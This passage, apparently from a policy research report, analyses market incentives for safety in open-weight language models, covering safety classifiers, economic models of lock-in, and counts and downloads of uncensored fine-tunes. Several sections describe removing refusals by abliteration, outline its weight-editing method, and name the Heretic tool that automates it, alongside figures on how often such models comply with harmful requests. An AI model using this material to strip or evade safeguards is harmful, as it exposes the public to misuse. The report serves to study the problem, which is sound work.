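The survey can't separate the effect of safety from these other differences. It compares open models with closed ones rather than strict open models with permissive ones, and half of the developers used both open and closed models, perhaps often for different jobs. The production rate would be the same whether a company kept an open model out of production because it had too few safeguards, because it refused too much, or because nobody wanted to maintain the servers.

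Another possible sign of demand is the supply of open safety classifiers, which are models that screen content. Meta offers Llama Guard, which checks requests and answers for harmful material. OpenAI offers gpt-oss-safeguard in two sizes, which checks whether content breaks a policy written by the company using it. It can also provide its reasoning for that company to audit. According to OpenAI, companies can use it to filter a language model's inputs and outputs, and the licence allows commercial use. OpenAI also takes part in a community where safety staff and researchers share their experience with such tools.

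The existence of these classifiers shows that large developers expect some demand for them, but it doesn't show how many companies run them. Even heavy use wouldn't establish that companies that want safe products also want strict base models. A company that screens everything against its own policy has less need for a model that refuses by itself, and may prefer a looser one so that only its own rules apply.

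Developers choosing a base model also have trouble judging how safe it is. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a convening on openness and AI safety, urges them to consult safety benchmarks, but notes a lack of benchmarks for multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. Developers can't favor safer models if they have no way to measure safety.

### A formal model of the incentives

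Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyzes mathematically what happens when companies bear the losses from accidents. In the analysis, one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot makes bookings cheaper to handle, but it may give bad legal advice about a cancellation, which damages the agency's reputation or leads to a fine. More safety training makes such accidents rarer.

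The participants make their decisions in this order:

1. The provider chooses how much safety training to do.
2. Each agency bargains separately with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency chooses how much safety training to add with its own data.
4. The agencies choose how much to sell, and prices adjust to demand.

Tsoy solves this backwards. He first works out how much the agencies will sell at any cost level, then how much training they will add, then the fees, and finally what the provider will do, anticipating all this.

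An agency's cost per booking is

c = a + b / n^β

where n is the total amount of safety training, a is the cost that would remain even with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost when n is 1, and β determines how quickly training reduces that extra cost. The total combines the provider's training with the agency's own. The provider's counts for less per example, because general data suits an agency's business less well than its own data does.

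For illustration, let a be $5, b be $1 and β be 0.5.

| Units of safety training (n) | Cost per booking |
|---|---|
| 1 | $6.00 |
| 4 | $5.50 |
| 25 | $5.20 |
| 100 | $5.10 |

The first three additional units save 50 cents per booking, while the 75 units between 25 and 100 save only 10 cents. Eventually, another unit costs more than it earns. Tsoy's formula gives a most profitable total of about 40 units if the provider does no additional training, a unit costs an agency $2, and each extra dollar of cost per booking reduces the agency's profit by $1,000.

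When an agency lowers its costs, it can sell more and take customers from its rivals, so some of its gain comes at their expense. With five agencies whose services are partly interchangeable (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), an extra dollar of cost at one agency would raise its rivals' combined profit by about $571, so the industry would lose only $429. The industry's profit would be highest if each agency had about 23 units of training, but the agencies choose 40 because each ignores its rivals' losses. This is why Tsoy finds that downstream firms generally invest more in safety than would be best for the industry's profit.

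Lower costs also benefit customers. If their gains count as well, the best level of investment in this example is about 42 units, slightly more than the agencies choose. When competition is fiercer, the agencies can exceed even this level. But the calculation leaves out any harm that accidents do to customers beyond what the agencies pay. Competition can also reduce safety in Tsoy's model, because when more agencies share the market, each has fewer sales over which to spread the cost of training.

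The provider's incentives are weaker. Its safety training helps every agency, but the provider benefits only through the fees they pay. Suppose additional training would cost the provider $300 and be worth $100 to each of the five agencies, for a combined net gain of $200. If the provider can get only half of the added value in each negotiation, it receives $250 and doesn't do the training. The agencies would be willing to pay more between them, but they bargain one at a time, after the provider has decided. With ten agencies, the provider would receive $500 and do the training, so in Tsoy's model the provider may underinvest but doesn't always.

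A minimum standard can correct some of this. If regulators require the agencies' chatbots to have at least 30 units of training, nothing changes in the example, because the agencies already choose 40. If they require 60, total training rises, and the provider does at least as much as before. A minimum for the provider's own model also raises total safety or leaves it the same. In an earlier analysis by Laufer and colleagues, by contrast, weak regulation could reduce safety. A moderate standard can increase the industry's profit by making the provider do training that the agencies would have liked to buy. With a very strict one, agencies may give up on AI or the provider may leave the market. Shifting some existing liability from the agencies to the provider has no effect on safety, because the provider recovers the cost through higher fees.

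Tsoy's model leaves out much of the case against safety features. It assumes that additional safety training never makes the language model less useful, so the training can't cause more over-refusal or a larger safety tax. It also covers only everyday failures that a firm can expect to pay for, such as bad advice or toxic replies, and excludes catastrophic risks. Misuse by strangers costs the travel agencies in the model nothing. The results therefore support the claim that companies want their own products to be safe, but not the claim that they want a language model to be hard for other people to misuse.

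### What changes when the weights are free

Tsoy discusses open-weight models only briefly, as an alternative for agencies bargaining with a provider. Having this alternative lowers the fee the agencies pay but doesn't change how much safety training they or the provider do. An agency that actually uses the open model has to do any further training itself. Total safety is then generally lower, because no provider is doing additional work that helps all the agencies at once.

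Users can run an open model for the cost of the computing power alone, as the economists Nagle and Yue point out in an article from MIT Sloan. There is no access fee, which in Tsoy's model is the provider's only reward for safety. Tsoy does not model the decisions of an open model's developer, but this suggests that a developer who gives the weights away would have no reason to do more than the minimum on safety, however much the agencies wanted it.

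The agencies would still try to prevent accidents, but each would have to repeat work that the developer could have done once for everyone. A hobbyist with no customers would add no safety features to those that came with the release. Shared tools such as open classifiers could replace some of the missing work if someone pays to develop them.

In practice, developers can also benefit from safety features through their other businesses. OpenAI and Google also sell closed models, and a scandal over an open release could hurt those sales. Alibaba sells cloud computing and may gain customers if companies trust its Qwen models. These benefits could be large, but they will vary a lot between developers. Demand for safety among companies that deploy models therefore doesn't automatically reward the developers who decide how much of it to build in.

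### Removing refusals without leaving the family

Hobbyists who dislike refusals have little business reason to want safety features, but they may not need to abandon a strict model family. Someone who likes Gemma except for its refusals can download an uncensored version made from Google's release. That person still uses a Gemma model and the software written for Gemma. Google may lose some downloads of the official model, but not much of its influence over what people build on.

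Removing refusals is still possible with recent models. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) found that it has not become uniformly harder in newer releases, though some keep more of their refusals after the procedure than their predecessors did.

This argument works only if an uncensored version is nearly as good as the original. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, the official Qwen3.5-27B scores 84.4% and a widely downloaded uncensored version scores 83.8%, a difference small enough to be noise. The gap is larger on TruthfulQA, which asks questions whose popular answer is false, such as whether juice fasts detoxify the body. The score falls from 40.3% to 34.5% in the version of the test with one correct answer per question, and from 58.3% to 51.4% in the version with several.

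The reason for the larger drop is unclear. Rejecting a popular but false answer may resemble refusing a request, or the modification may have made the model generally more agreeable. These figures come from a single uncensored model, and other ways of removing refusals may do more or less damage. Still, they suggest that a hobbyist who wants help with fiction or role-play loses very little by switching to an uncensored model, and that someone who relies on the model for facts loses more.

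The argument works less well for companies tied to the official release and for people who use hosted models, because they must accept over-refusal or choose another model family. It partly applies to application developers, who can fine-tune models themselves if they have the skill, but only 17% of Yaron's respondents used open-weight models that their team had fine-tuned.

Refusals drive away few adopters partly because the people who mind them most can remove them. This also limits how much harm refusals prevent, since some of those people are the ones refusals are meant to stop. Refusals can still protect people who use the official release, including a company's customers and anyone who would not look for an uncensored version.

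Data filtering is harder to undo, so it may protect against more determined people. But it also gives users with a legitimate need for the missing knowledge a stronger reason to choose another model family.

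## How early adoption could lock in weak safety norms

A third view is that safety features could matter a great deal even if they drive away only a few adopters, if those adopters are lost early. Suppose slightly more of the first users choose a loosely restricted model family. Other people then make fine-tunes, tools and tutorials for it. These attract users who have no opinion about refusals, and eventually some who would have preferred a stricter family. In the end nearly everyone uses the looser family, and its level of safety becomes what people expect of an open-weight model.

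Early adoption can lock in weak safety norms only if an early lead determines which model family wins, and that family's level of safety spreads as it is adopted. Economists have studied early leads since the 1980s, mostly with telephones, computers and video recorders in mind. The second condition depends on how open-weight models work.

### How popularity feeds on itself

A telephone is useless to its only owner and becomes more useful as other people get one. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) describes this network effect and two less direct ones. A popular type of personal computer is more useful because software companies write more programs for it, and a common make of car is easier to get repaired because more mechanics know how to fix it. Katz and Shapiro add that popular products are easier to find out about, and that buyers may treat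 popularity as a sign of quality. This may help explain why popularity matters so much on the Hugging Face Hub.

In Katz and Shapiro's model, a buyer will pay up to r + v(y) for a product, where r is what the product is worth to that buyer with no other users, y is the number of users the buyer expects it to have, and v(y) is the value those users add. Each extra user adds some value, but less than the one before.

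Buyers have to choose a product before they know how many others will choose it, so they rely on expectations, which can be self-fulfilling. If people expect one seller to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it does dominate. With the same costs and tastes, the market can end up with one seller, several equal ones, or a large one and a small one. Open-weight models are free to download, so expectations would affect how much effort people put into a model more than what they pay for it. For instance, a programmer who expects Qwen to dominate has more reason to learn it and write tools for it.

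In *Installed Base and Compatibility*, Farrell and Saloner (1986) explain why users may fail to leave a popular product for a better one. When people move to a new standard gradually, those who go first are at the greatest disadvantage, because few others use anything compatible. A company that moved early to a safer model family would find far fewer fine-tunes and much less advice than one that moved last. Everyone may therefore wait for someone else to go first, even if they would all gain by moving. Farrell and Saloner call this "excess inertia". They also describe "excess momentum", where people move too readily and strand the users of the old standard.

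### A worked example of lock-in

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Neither side is better, but once one gets far enough ahead, everyone else uses it too. An event as trivial as a dog running into the road could determine which side that is.

In Arthur's formal model, two technologies compete for two types of adopter, and each type naturally prefers a different technology. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, take whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment, and keep it. A technology becomes more valuable to new adopters as more people choose it.

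Suppose the technologies are a loose model family and a strict one. Hobbyists prefer the loose family, and companies prefer the strict one. The values are in arbitrary points.

| | Value of the loose family | Value of the strict family |
|---|---|---|
| To a hobbyist | 8, plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter of this family | 5, plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter of this family |
| To a company | 4, plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter of this family | 8, plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter of this family |

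At first, hobbyists choose the loose family and companies choose the strict one. A company values the strict family 4 points more, so it will switch to the loose one when that family is 40 adopters ahead (4 ÷ 0.1). If 140 adopters have chosen the loose family and 100 the strict one, the next company would get 4 + 14 = 18 points from the loose family and 8 + 10 = 18 from the strict one. If it breaks the tie by following the majority, hobbyists and companies will all choose the loose family from then on, and its lead will keep growing. Hobbyists would switch to the strict family if it got 30 adopters ahead (3 ÷ 0.1).

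If hobbyists and companies are equally common, the lead is equally likely to rise or fall by one with each adopter until it reaches one of these limits. The chance that the loose family wins is 30 ÷ (30 + 40), or 43%. On average, about 1,200 adopters choose before either family wins. The loose family can therefore win by luck even though adopters as a group would be better off with the strict one, which is worth 6.5 points to the average adopter, compared with 6 for the loose one, leaving out network effects.

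Luck matters less if one group is larger. Arthur notes that the lead then drifts in one direction. The standard formula for a gambler with uneven odds gives these results for the example:

| Hobbyists' share of adopters | Chance that the loose family wins |
|---|---|
| 50% | 43% |
| 51% | 74% |
| 52% | 91% |
| 55% | 99.8% |

If 55% of adopters are hobbyists, the loose family will almost certainly take the whole market, although the average adopter would be slightly better off if everyone used the strict one (6.35 points compared with 6.2). Without network effects, the loose family would have 55% of the market and the strict one 45%.

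Stronger network effects make the outcome depend more on chance. If each earlier adopter adds 0.5 points instead of 0.1, companies switch to the loose family once it is 8 adopters ahead, and hobbyists switch to the strict family once it is 6 ahead. A short run of luck can then decide which family wins, and the loose family's chance of winning when 55% of adopters are hobbyists falls to 74%.

These results depend on the benefits of popularity growing without limit. Arthur points out that two technologies can share the market if the benefits level off. Suppose they stop growing at 2 points for each family, once it has 20 adopters. A company that values the strict family at 8 points even with no other users could then never get more than 6 from the loose one, so both families would survive. Open-weight models are probably closer to this case, since the thousandth tutorial helps a new user much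 less than the tenth.

The adopters in Arthur's analysis also never switch technologies. But someone who runs an AI model at home can download another in minutes, though a company may need much longer to test a replacement in a finished product.

### Weak security first, more later

The closest argument to the one about open-weight models concerns software security. Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that companies competing to establish a platform, such as an operating system, have good commercial reasons to neglect security at first.

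A platform needs outside developers to write applications for it. Those applications attract users, who attract more developers, so an early lead is valuable. Anderson describes the resulting attitude as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and considers it rational in many such markets.

Security takes time to build and gets in the way of the developers a platform needs. Windows 95 and 98 had little security support. Windows NT had access controls, which limit what each program may do, but most applications ran with administrator privileges, so the controls often made no difference. Stricter controls would have made applications harder to write. *Security Economics* (Anderson, 2012) argues that Windows was insecure because Microsoft had to appeal to developers at least as much as to users to beat the Mac and OS/2, not because its engineers were careless.

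Refusals are a similar obstacle for application developers who build on an open-weight model. If a model family's popularity depends on these developers, its owner has a reason to minimize refusals, even if most ordinary users wouldn't mind them.

The people who choose a platform also don't suffer all the harm caused by weak security. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might happily pay $100 to protect their own computers from attack, but hardly $1 to stop attackers using those computers against Amazon or Microsoft. Users can't easily judge security either. Anderson and Moore, in *Information Security Economics*, compare the security market to a used-car market where buyers can't tell good cars from bad. Buyers won't pay extra for quality they can't see, so sellers have little reason to provide it. The problem could be worse with language models, because users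 notice refusals that annoy them but rarely learn of the harm that refusals prevent.

According to Anderson and Moore, a vendor that has become dominant may add more security than customers need, in a form that makes leaving harder. Anderson saw an example in Trusted Computing, a plan by Microsoft, Intel and others to put a security chip in personal computers. He thought it was better designed to tie customers to Windows and Office than to prevent infections.

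This suggests that a platform that wins while neglecting safety may still tighten its rules later. But an open-weight developer has less power to do so than Microsoft had, because Microsoft can update computers that already run Windows. The developer can only make its next release stricter, and it has less to gain from doing so because it charges no access fee. It might do better to offer its next model only as a paid service, which would be safer in some respects but would not affect the weights already in circulation.

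Anderson's argument explains Microsoft's conduct well, but he doesn't compare Windows with a similar platform that lost because its security was stronger. The argument is therefore better evidence of a vendor's incentives than of how many developers or users strong security would have driven away.

### The objection that harmful lock-in is rare

Early choices often influence later ones, which economists call path dependence. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, accept this but deny that it usually leaves people with something worse than they could have had. They distinguish three kinds of path dependence, which would look like this for open-weight models:

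| What happened | Example | Is it a market failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance decided between equally good options | A loose family won, but a strict one would have served people no better | No |
| People made a reasonable choice that they later regretted | A loose family won, and serious misuse that nobody could have foreseen came to light afterwards | No |
| People ended up with a worse option although a better one was known and achievable | A loose family won although people knew that a strict one would be better overall and had a workable way to get it | Yes |

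Liebowitz and Margolis say that writers on the subject often treat evidence of harmless or unforeseeable path dependence as evidence of the avoidable kind. They think avoidable mistakes are rare because people who lose from a bad standard have a reason to look for a way out. They don't count keeping a standard as a mistake if organising a change would cost more than it is worth.

Arthur's model leaves out some ways people might avoid a bad outcome. Nobody in it owns or promotes a technology, and adopters don't look ahead. In reality, Google or Alibaba could subsidise early users, advertise a model before its release or pay for missing tools. A developer that expected large future benefits could use these methods to make up for a slow start, whether its model family was strict or loose.

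Paul David, an economic historian who helped to introduce the idea of path dependence, replied in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* (David, 2000) that the critics confuse path dependence with market failure. A process is path dependent if its history keeps affecting its outcome, whether that outcome is good or bad. He thinks the useful question for governments is whether now is the time to intervene in a particular market.

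In the example of hobbyists and companies, improving the strict family helps only if it happens early enough. Suppose a funder pays for training that reduces the strict family's over-refusal, making it worth one more point to every adopter. If the improvement is there from the start and hobbyists and companies are equal in number, the loose family's chance of winning falls from 43% to 29%. Once the loose family is 1,000 adopters ahead, the same improvement has no effect, because even a company is already 96 points better off with the loose family. Arthur warns that subsidies are hard to get right in such markets, since small ones don't help a technology that has already lost and large ones can drive out the winner.

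Liebowitz and Margolis's objection also has less force for safety than for most product standards. The owner of a bad video recorder knows it is bad and can complain or buy another, but the victims of an AI model's misuse are often outsiders who can't offer anyone a deal to switch to a safer model. A market could therefore settle on a level of safety that is too low for society even if every adopter is content.

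To establish lock-in, someone would have to show that different early choices would have led to a different level of safety today. Harm to strangers doesn't show this. If most users prefer models with weak safeguards and aren't harmed by misuse, they will choose those models with or without network effects.

### Network effects among open-weight models

Several things that build up around a popular model family could make it more attractive to new users. They differ in how much they also help users of other families.

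| Source of network effects | How it helps new users of a popular family | How much it helps users of other families |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives | Someone may already have made the fine-tune or quantized copy they need | Very little, because a fine-tune can't be moved to a different model |
| Tools | Programs for running and training models are likely to support the family early and well | A lot, because the main tools support many families |
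| Formats | They can find files that are ready to run | A lot, because formats such as GGUF work for many families |
| Tutorials | They can find answers to common problems | Somewhat, because much of the advice applies to any model |
| Shared skills | Companies can find staff who know the family | A lot, though each family has its own quirks |

In Katz and Shapiro's model, companies with compatible products share one network, so a new customer of either company benefits the customers of both. When all products are compatible, the model has only one outcome, in which identical firms have equal sales, and customers' expectations can no longer make one of them dominant.

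Shared software weakens the case for lock-in to a model family. The program vLLM runs Llama, Qwen and Gemma, so an improvement made for Qwen users may help Llama users too. In that respect, growth in the number of people who use open-weight models favours open models as a whole more than any one family.

Katz and Shapiro expect companies with large networks to resist compatibility, because it helps their smaller rivals. But one company can sometimes make its products compatible without the other's consent. In the 1960s, for example, Honeywell developed a program that let its computers run software written for IBM machines. Compatibility is easier to achieve with open-weight models, because anyone can examine the files and write a converter.

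*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) lists converters and multi-homing among the ways users of different systems can work together. Multi-homing means using several systems at once, which many AI developers already do, according to SlashData's survey. A company that uses one model for coding and another for translation doesn't need either to become the standard. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in a survey of research on network effects, find that competition between incompatible networks tends to tip towards one of them, after which newcomers struggle to enter. Compatible tools and multi-homing both make this less likely.

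Derivatives are the strongest candidate for a network effect that favors one model family. Qwen already has a huge number of them, while a new family starts with none. But a fine-tune of one Qwen release can't simply be transferred to the next. People have to repeat the training, and they could do so on a rival's model instead. An established family would keep some advantage from its reputation and its users' habits, but many of its derivatives lose value with each new generation.

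### Whether safety comes with the family

Even if one model family won permanently, that would lock in the level of safety only if users couldn't add or remove safety features themselves. If they can, the worked example changes a lot.

Suppose a hobbyist can remove the strict family's refusals, or find a copy without them. After subtracting half a point for the effort, that family is worth 7.5 points to the hobbyist instead of 5, before network effects. A company can add a filter and some refusal training to the loose family. After subtracting one point for that work, the loose family is worth 7 points to the company instead of 4. Both groups now care much less about which family they use. Hobbyists will switch to the strict family when it is 5 adopters ahead, and companies will switch to the loose one when it is 10 ahead. With equal numbers of hobbyists and companies, one family wins after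 about 50 adopters on average, instead of 1,200.

Whichever model family becomes dominant, hobbyists use it without refusals and companies use it with safeguards. Because users can change the safety features, they get locked in to one family sooner, but the level of safety no longer depends on which family it is.

How well this applies to real models depends on the safety feature. Companies can easily use an external filter from one model family with another, for example by putting Meta's Llama Guard in front of a Qwen model. Refusal training is easy to remove but harder to add well. Licence terms are more closely tied to a family because they usually cover its derivatives, but users can ignore them.

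The argument for lock-in is strongest for data filtering, because its presence or absence is hard to reverse in a trained model. If an unfiltered model family became dominant, nobody could go back and filter the text it had learned from. Someone might train a copy to forget dangerous material, but the original would remain available. Restoring the missing knowledge to a filtered family might also be a struggle. Even so, the developer can make a different choice when it trains a new model from scratch.

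A filter that a company adds to a model with weak safeguards protects only that company's customers, while safeguards left in the model can also protect the public from other users. Under a weak norm, companies that want more safety can therefore add safeguards for themselves, but the public is still exposed to people who use the model without them.

Many users have no preference about safety and use a model as it comes. They get whatever level of safety the winning model family has by default, even if changing it would be easy. They could also help a family win sooner, because they have no safety preference that would keep them from choosing the one that is ahead. If most users are like this, the early success of a model family with lax safeguards could weaken safety norms even if there were no technical obstacle to making it safer.

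A model family's behavior can also spread through training data, as ChatGPT's refusals did. If developers train new models on a dominant family's answers, those models may become similarly permissive or strict. That level of safety could persist after the family falls out of use, unless developers filter the answers or add their own safety training.

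## How popular uncensored fine-tunes are

Hobbyists who dislike a model's refusals can download an uncensored version, so the popularity of these versions roughly indicates how many people mind refusals enough to seek an alternative. Uncensored models are easy to find on the Hugging Face Hub because their makers usually advertise the missing refusals in the name. Counting them all is harder because uploaders don't have to label models correctly, and one modified model can reappear as dozens of quantized copies.

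Researchers have published three large counts of uncensored models. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* relied on a keyword search. *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, by Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), also traced the models and training data each one came from. The latest, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) by the AI security company 10a Labs, separated original modifications from repackaged copies.

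| | Sokhansanj | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data up to | 9 September 2025 | 1 July 2025 | Early March 2026 |
| Search method | Keywords | Keywords and the names of well-known models | Keywords in three languages, plus everything from 15 prolific producers |
| Classifier | Fixed rules that kept text-generating models | A neural network that used links between models and datasets | GPT-5, in a single pass |
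| Result | 8,608 repositories | 11,598 models | 3,471 originals, 8,164 compressed copies and 547 merged models |
| Main weakness | Includes role-play models that may still refuse | Includes official releases that never had safeguards | Nobody measured the error rate |

### How many there are

A keyword search can pick up models that still refuse. Sokhansanj searched for words such as "uncensored" and "abliterated" (edited to remove refusals), but also "roleplay", "unlock" and "freed". Training a model for role-play doesn't necessarily remove its refusals, so the total of 8,608 is probably too high. When Lin and colleagues tested simple keyword matching on models whose status they already knew, it classified only 74% correctly. 10a Labs used GPT-5 to filter 17,727 search results and rejected 30% as false positives. If Sokhansanj's search had a similar error rate, about 2,600 of the 8,608 repositories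 wouldn't belong in the count.

Many of the others have clearly lost their refusals. Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones with 50 requests on subjects such as fraud and election disinformation. The modified models complied at least partly with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified ones. GPT-5 judged the answers, and in a sample of 300 it almost always agreed with Sokhansanj about whether a model had complied. But a script had picked the 20 from models that already looked altered, so we can't tell from this test how many of the 8,608 were ordinary models. Compliance also varied a lot among the unmodified models. One of them, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had retrained, complied with 39% of the requests even though the uncensoring community hadn't altered it.

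Lin and colleagues wanted to identify uncensored models even when their descriptions don't mention missing safeguards. For example, the description of ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B doesn't mention them, but it names a training dataset that contains harmful text. The team built a graph linking each model and dataset to whatever people later made from it. They labelled 1,218 uncensored models, 1,218 models with safety training and 171 datasets, then trained a neural network to classify the rest using their descriptions and those of the models and datasets linked to them.

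The network classified about 99% of the labelled models correctly, but these were fairly easy cases. The team had chosen them because a directory, tag or description already gave the answer. The team also tested 84 of the models that the network had classified as uncensored by asking them 55 harmful questions. On average, these models answered 69% of the questions without a recognisable refusal, compared with 23% for a group of models with safeguards.

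A bigger problem is that Lin and colleagues count any model without proper safeguards as uncensored, even if it never had any. Seven of the ten most downloaded models on their list are developers' own releases, three from the French company Mistral and four early models from the research group EleutherAI. These seven account for about 73 million downloads, roughly 40% of the total for all 11,598 models. The paper highlights one of them, Mistral-7B-v0.1, as an "uncensored" model with over 19 million downloads. Its popularity isn't evidence that people want refusals removed, because Mistral released it without any.

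In the two counts that identify copies, most of the uncensored models are copies. Compressed versions make up three quarters of Lin and colleagues' total, and 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed versions per original. Three accounts made 52% of the copies in 10a Labs' data. The largest, mradermacher, takes requests from users and has automated much of the work. There were therefore only a few thousand distinct uncensored models by early 2026, on a site with more than two million models.

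A model can also lose some of its safety training by accident, without being labeled uncensored. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) trained a small Gemma model on 15,000 ordinary examples, not selected for harmful content, and the share of its answers that a classifier rated toxic rose from 1.1% to 8.8%. An abliterated version of a later Gemma model gave toxic answers 0.8% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the official version. Someone who downloads a fine-tune for an unrelated purpose may therefore get weaker safeguards than someone who looks for an uncensored model.

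### How many downloads they get

By September 2025, the Hub had recorded 43.1 million downloads for all the uncensored models that Sokhansanj found, compared with 38.4 million for one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The uncensored total omits about a tenth of the repositories, for which the Hub gave no figures, but includes role-play models that may still refuse requests.

The number of uncensored models on the Hub is a poor guide to how many people use them, because a few accounts receive most of the downloads. Of the 1,303 accounts in Sokhansanj's data, the top five received 60.6% of the downloads and the top 20 received 85.8%. (The paper's abstract gives the first figure as the share of the top 5% of accounts, or about 65 accounts, but the detailed results contradict this.) Of the models that Lin and colleagues identified, 92% had no more than 10,000 downloads. One account's copy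 of SicariusSicariiStuff's *Qwen3.5 4B Abliterated* (2026) had six downloads in a month.

It is less clear which formats people download. Sokhansanj reports that quantized copies made up 47.5% of the repositories but only 10.1% of the downloads. Yet mradermacher, an account that mainly publishes quantized copies, alone received 21.5% of the downloads. The discrepancy may arise because Sokhansanj inferred the formats from descriptions that were often incomplete. The 10.1% figure may therefore understate how much of the audience was hobbyists with ordinary computers.

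Dividing the 43.1 million by an estimate of all downloads would give a meaningful market share only if both figures counted downloads the same way. Sokhansanj used the Hub's raw totals. Longpre and colleagues, who found that 21% of downloads went to fine-tunes and 4% to quantized copies, removed repeat downloads by the same user on the same day. Dividing a raw total for uncensored models by a deduplicated total for the whole Hub would make uncensored models look more popular than they are. The comparison with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct avoids this problem because both figures are raw.

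### Compared with the official versions

The closest comparison for an uncensored model is the official release it was made from. The two are the same size and have nearly the same abilities, so a difference in their downloads is less likely to reflect quality than a difference in downloads between models from separate families.

The table covers three pairs. The official figures come from Google's *Gemma 4* collection and Qwen's collection on the Hub, and the figures for the uncensored versions come from listings Hugging Face published in June 2026. Each figure covers one month. The official Qwen figure is from late July, about six weeks later than the others. Likes are endorsements from people with Hub accounts.

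| Official model | Its monthly downloads | Monthly downloads of an uncensored version | Uncensored downloads as a share of official ones | Uncensored likes as a share of official ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 5.70 million | 437,000 | 7.7% | 64% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 11.45 million | 205,000 | 1.8% | 17% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 6.45 million | 61,900 | 1.0% | 4% |

In these pairs, the official release had 13 to 104 times as many downloads as the uncensored version. Other kinds of fine-tune can be just as popular as uncensored ones. The Hugging Face listing with the uncensored 26B model also included a coding fine-tune of Gemma 4 12B with 359,000 downloads.

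Each row in the table covers only one uncensored version, and most popular models have several, but the others may not add many downloads. For example, QWAw's list *Uncensored* showed 796,000 monthly downloads in late May 2026 for the version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B by HauhauCS, the account that also made both uncensored Gemma models in the table. A rival version, *Huihui Qwen3.5 35B A3B abliterated*, had 23,453 in a month that spring.

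The official totals are also incomplete because they leave out other accounts' quantized copies of the official model, which many home users download instead. Including these copies would lower the uncensored share. The way the Hub counts GGUF files could also inflate the figures for uncensored versions.

But the download totals for official models include a lot of traffic from companies' servers and automated tests, which have little reason to fetch an uncensored model. The uncensored share among hobbyists is likely to be higher than the downloads suggest. Likes support this, since the uncensored Gemma 4 E4B had less than a tenth of the downloads of Google's own release but nearly two thirds as many likes (789 compared with 1,233). This may be partly because hobbyists click "like" more often than company engineers do, but the likes still show that the uncensored model matters to a good number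 of people.

Uncensored models are also popular compared with other fine-tunes. In 2024, Hawkins and colleagues looked for the most downloaded community versions of six small models from Google, Meta and Microsoft, leaving out quantized copies. The most popular versions had often been fine-tuned to remove refusals or to improve the model's command of other languages. The market was small, though. All the versions they chose for testing had just over 60,000 downloads combined in a month.

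These comparisons suggest that removing refusals is one of the main reasons hobbyists pick a modified model, though most downloads go to official releases. They can't measure how many people left a model family because of its refusals, since someone who stopped using Gemma altogether doesn't appear in its figures.

### How fast they are growing

The Hub listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and over 6,000 by May 2026, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story. To abliterate a model, someone finds a pattern of numbers in its internal activity that appears when it is about to refuse, then edits the weights, without retraining, so that the model can no longer produce that pattern.

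This tenfold rise overstates the growth of uncensored models overall, because abliteration has partly replaced older methods. In mid-2025, Lin and colleagues found 548 models made by abliteration and 1,620 made by training on data without refusals or with harmful content, not counting merged models and compressed copies. By the time of the NPR story, abliterated models outnumbered those made by other methods.

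Growth may also have slowed in mid-2026, though the figures are hard to compare. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that more than 6,500 models on the Hub had the tag "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July. That is barely more than NPR's figure for abliterated models alone two months earlier, and well below the number 10a Labs had found by March. A tag search misses models whose makers mention the change only in the name or description.

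Heretic is a tool that Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released in late 2025 to automate abliteration. Previously, people needed some understanding of a model's internal structure to find and remove the refusal direction. With Heretic, they type a command or two and may have an uncensored model within minutes. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that a $400 laptop is enough.

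10a Labs found that producers published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before Heretic, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of producers grew from roughly 640 to over 1,055. Heretic accounted for a little over half of the new models, so people using other methods must have published about 150 a month, well above the earlier average. Automation was therefore important but probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

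More uncensored models don't necessarily mean more demand for them. 10a Labs also counted applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that use or recommend uncensored models. Developers created about 30 of these a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began in mid-2025, several months before Heretic, and coincided with improvements to Ollama, a program that lets people install and run a model with one command. Easy installation seems to have mattered more to application developers than a wider choice of uncensored models.

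Downloads have probably grown as well. The 43.1 million that Sokhansanj counted average about 1.7 million a month from mid-2023, when the first big wave of uncensored models appeared, to September 2025. In May and June 2026, four models from HauhauCS alone together had about 2.2 million downloads a month, including 740,000 for an uncensored Qwen3.5-9B, according to Hugging Face. But official models have also become more popular, so uncensored models' share of downloads may not have grown. Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B, for example, had more than a quarter as many downloads in one month as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had in about a year.

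### What people do with them

A download can reflect regular use, curiosity, research or automated copying. Developers can't tell which, because people who run a model on their own computer don't send their requests to anyone.

Curiosity seems to explain some of the largest download figures. Hugging Face's page for *Gemma 4 E4B Uncensored HauhauCS Aggressive* showed 814,132 downloads for the month to late April 2026, soon after the model's release. By mid-June, the monthly figure had fallen by almost half, to 437,000. Many early users may have tried the model once or moved on to a newer one. But people can keep using a model without downloading it again, so the number of regular users may not have fallen.

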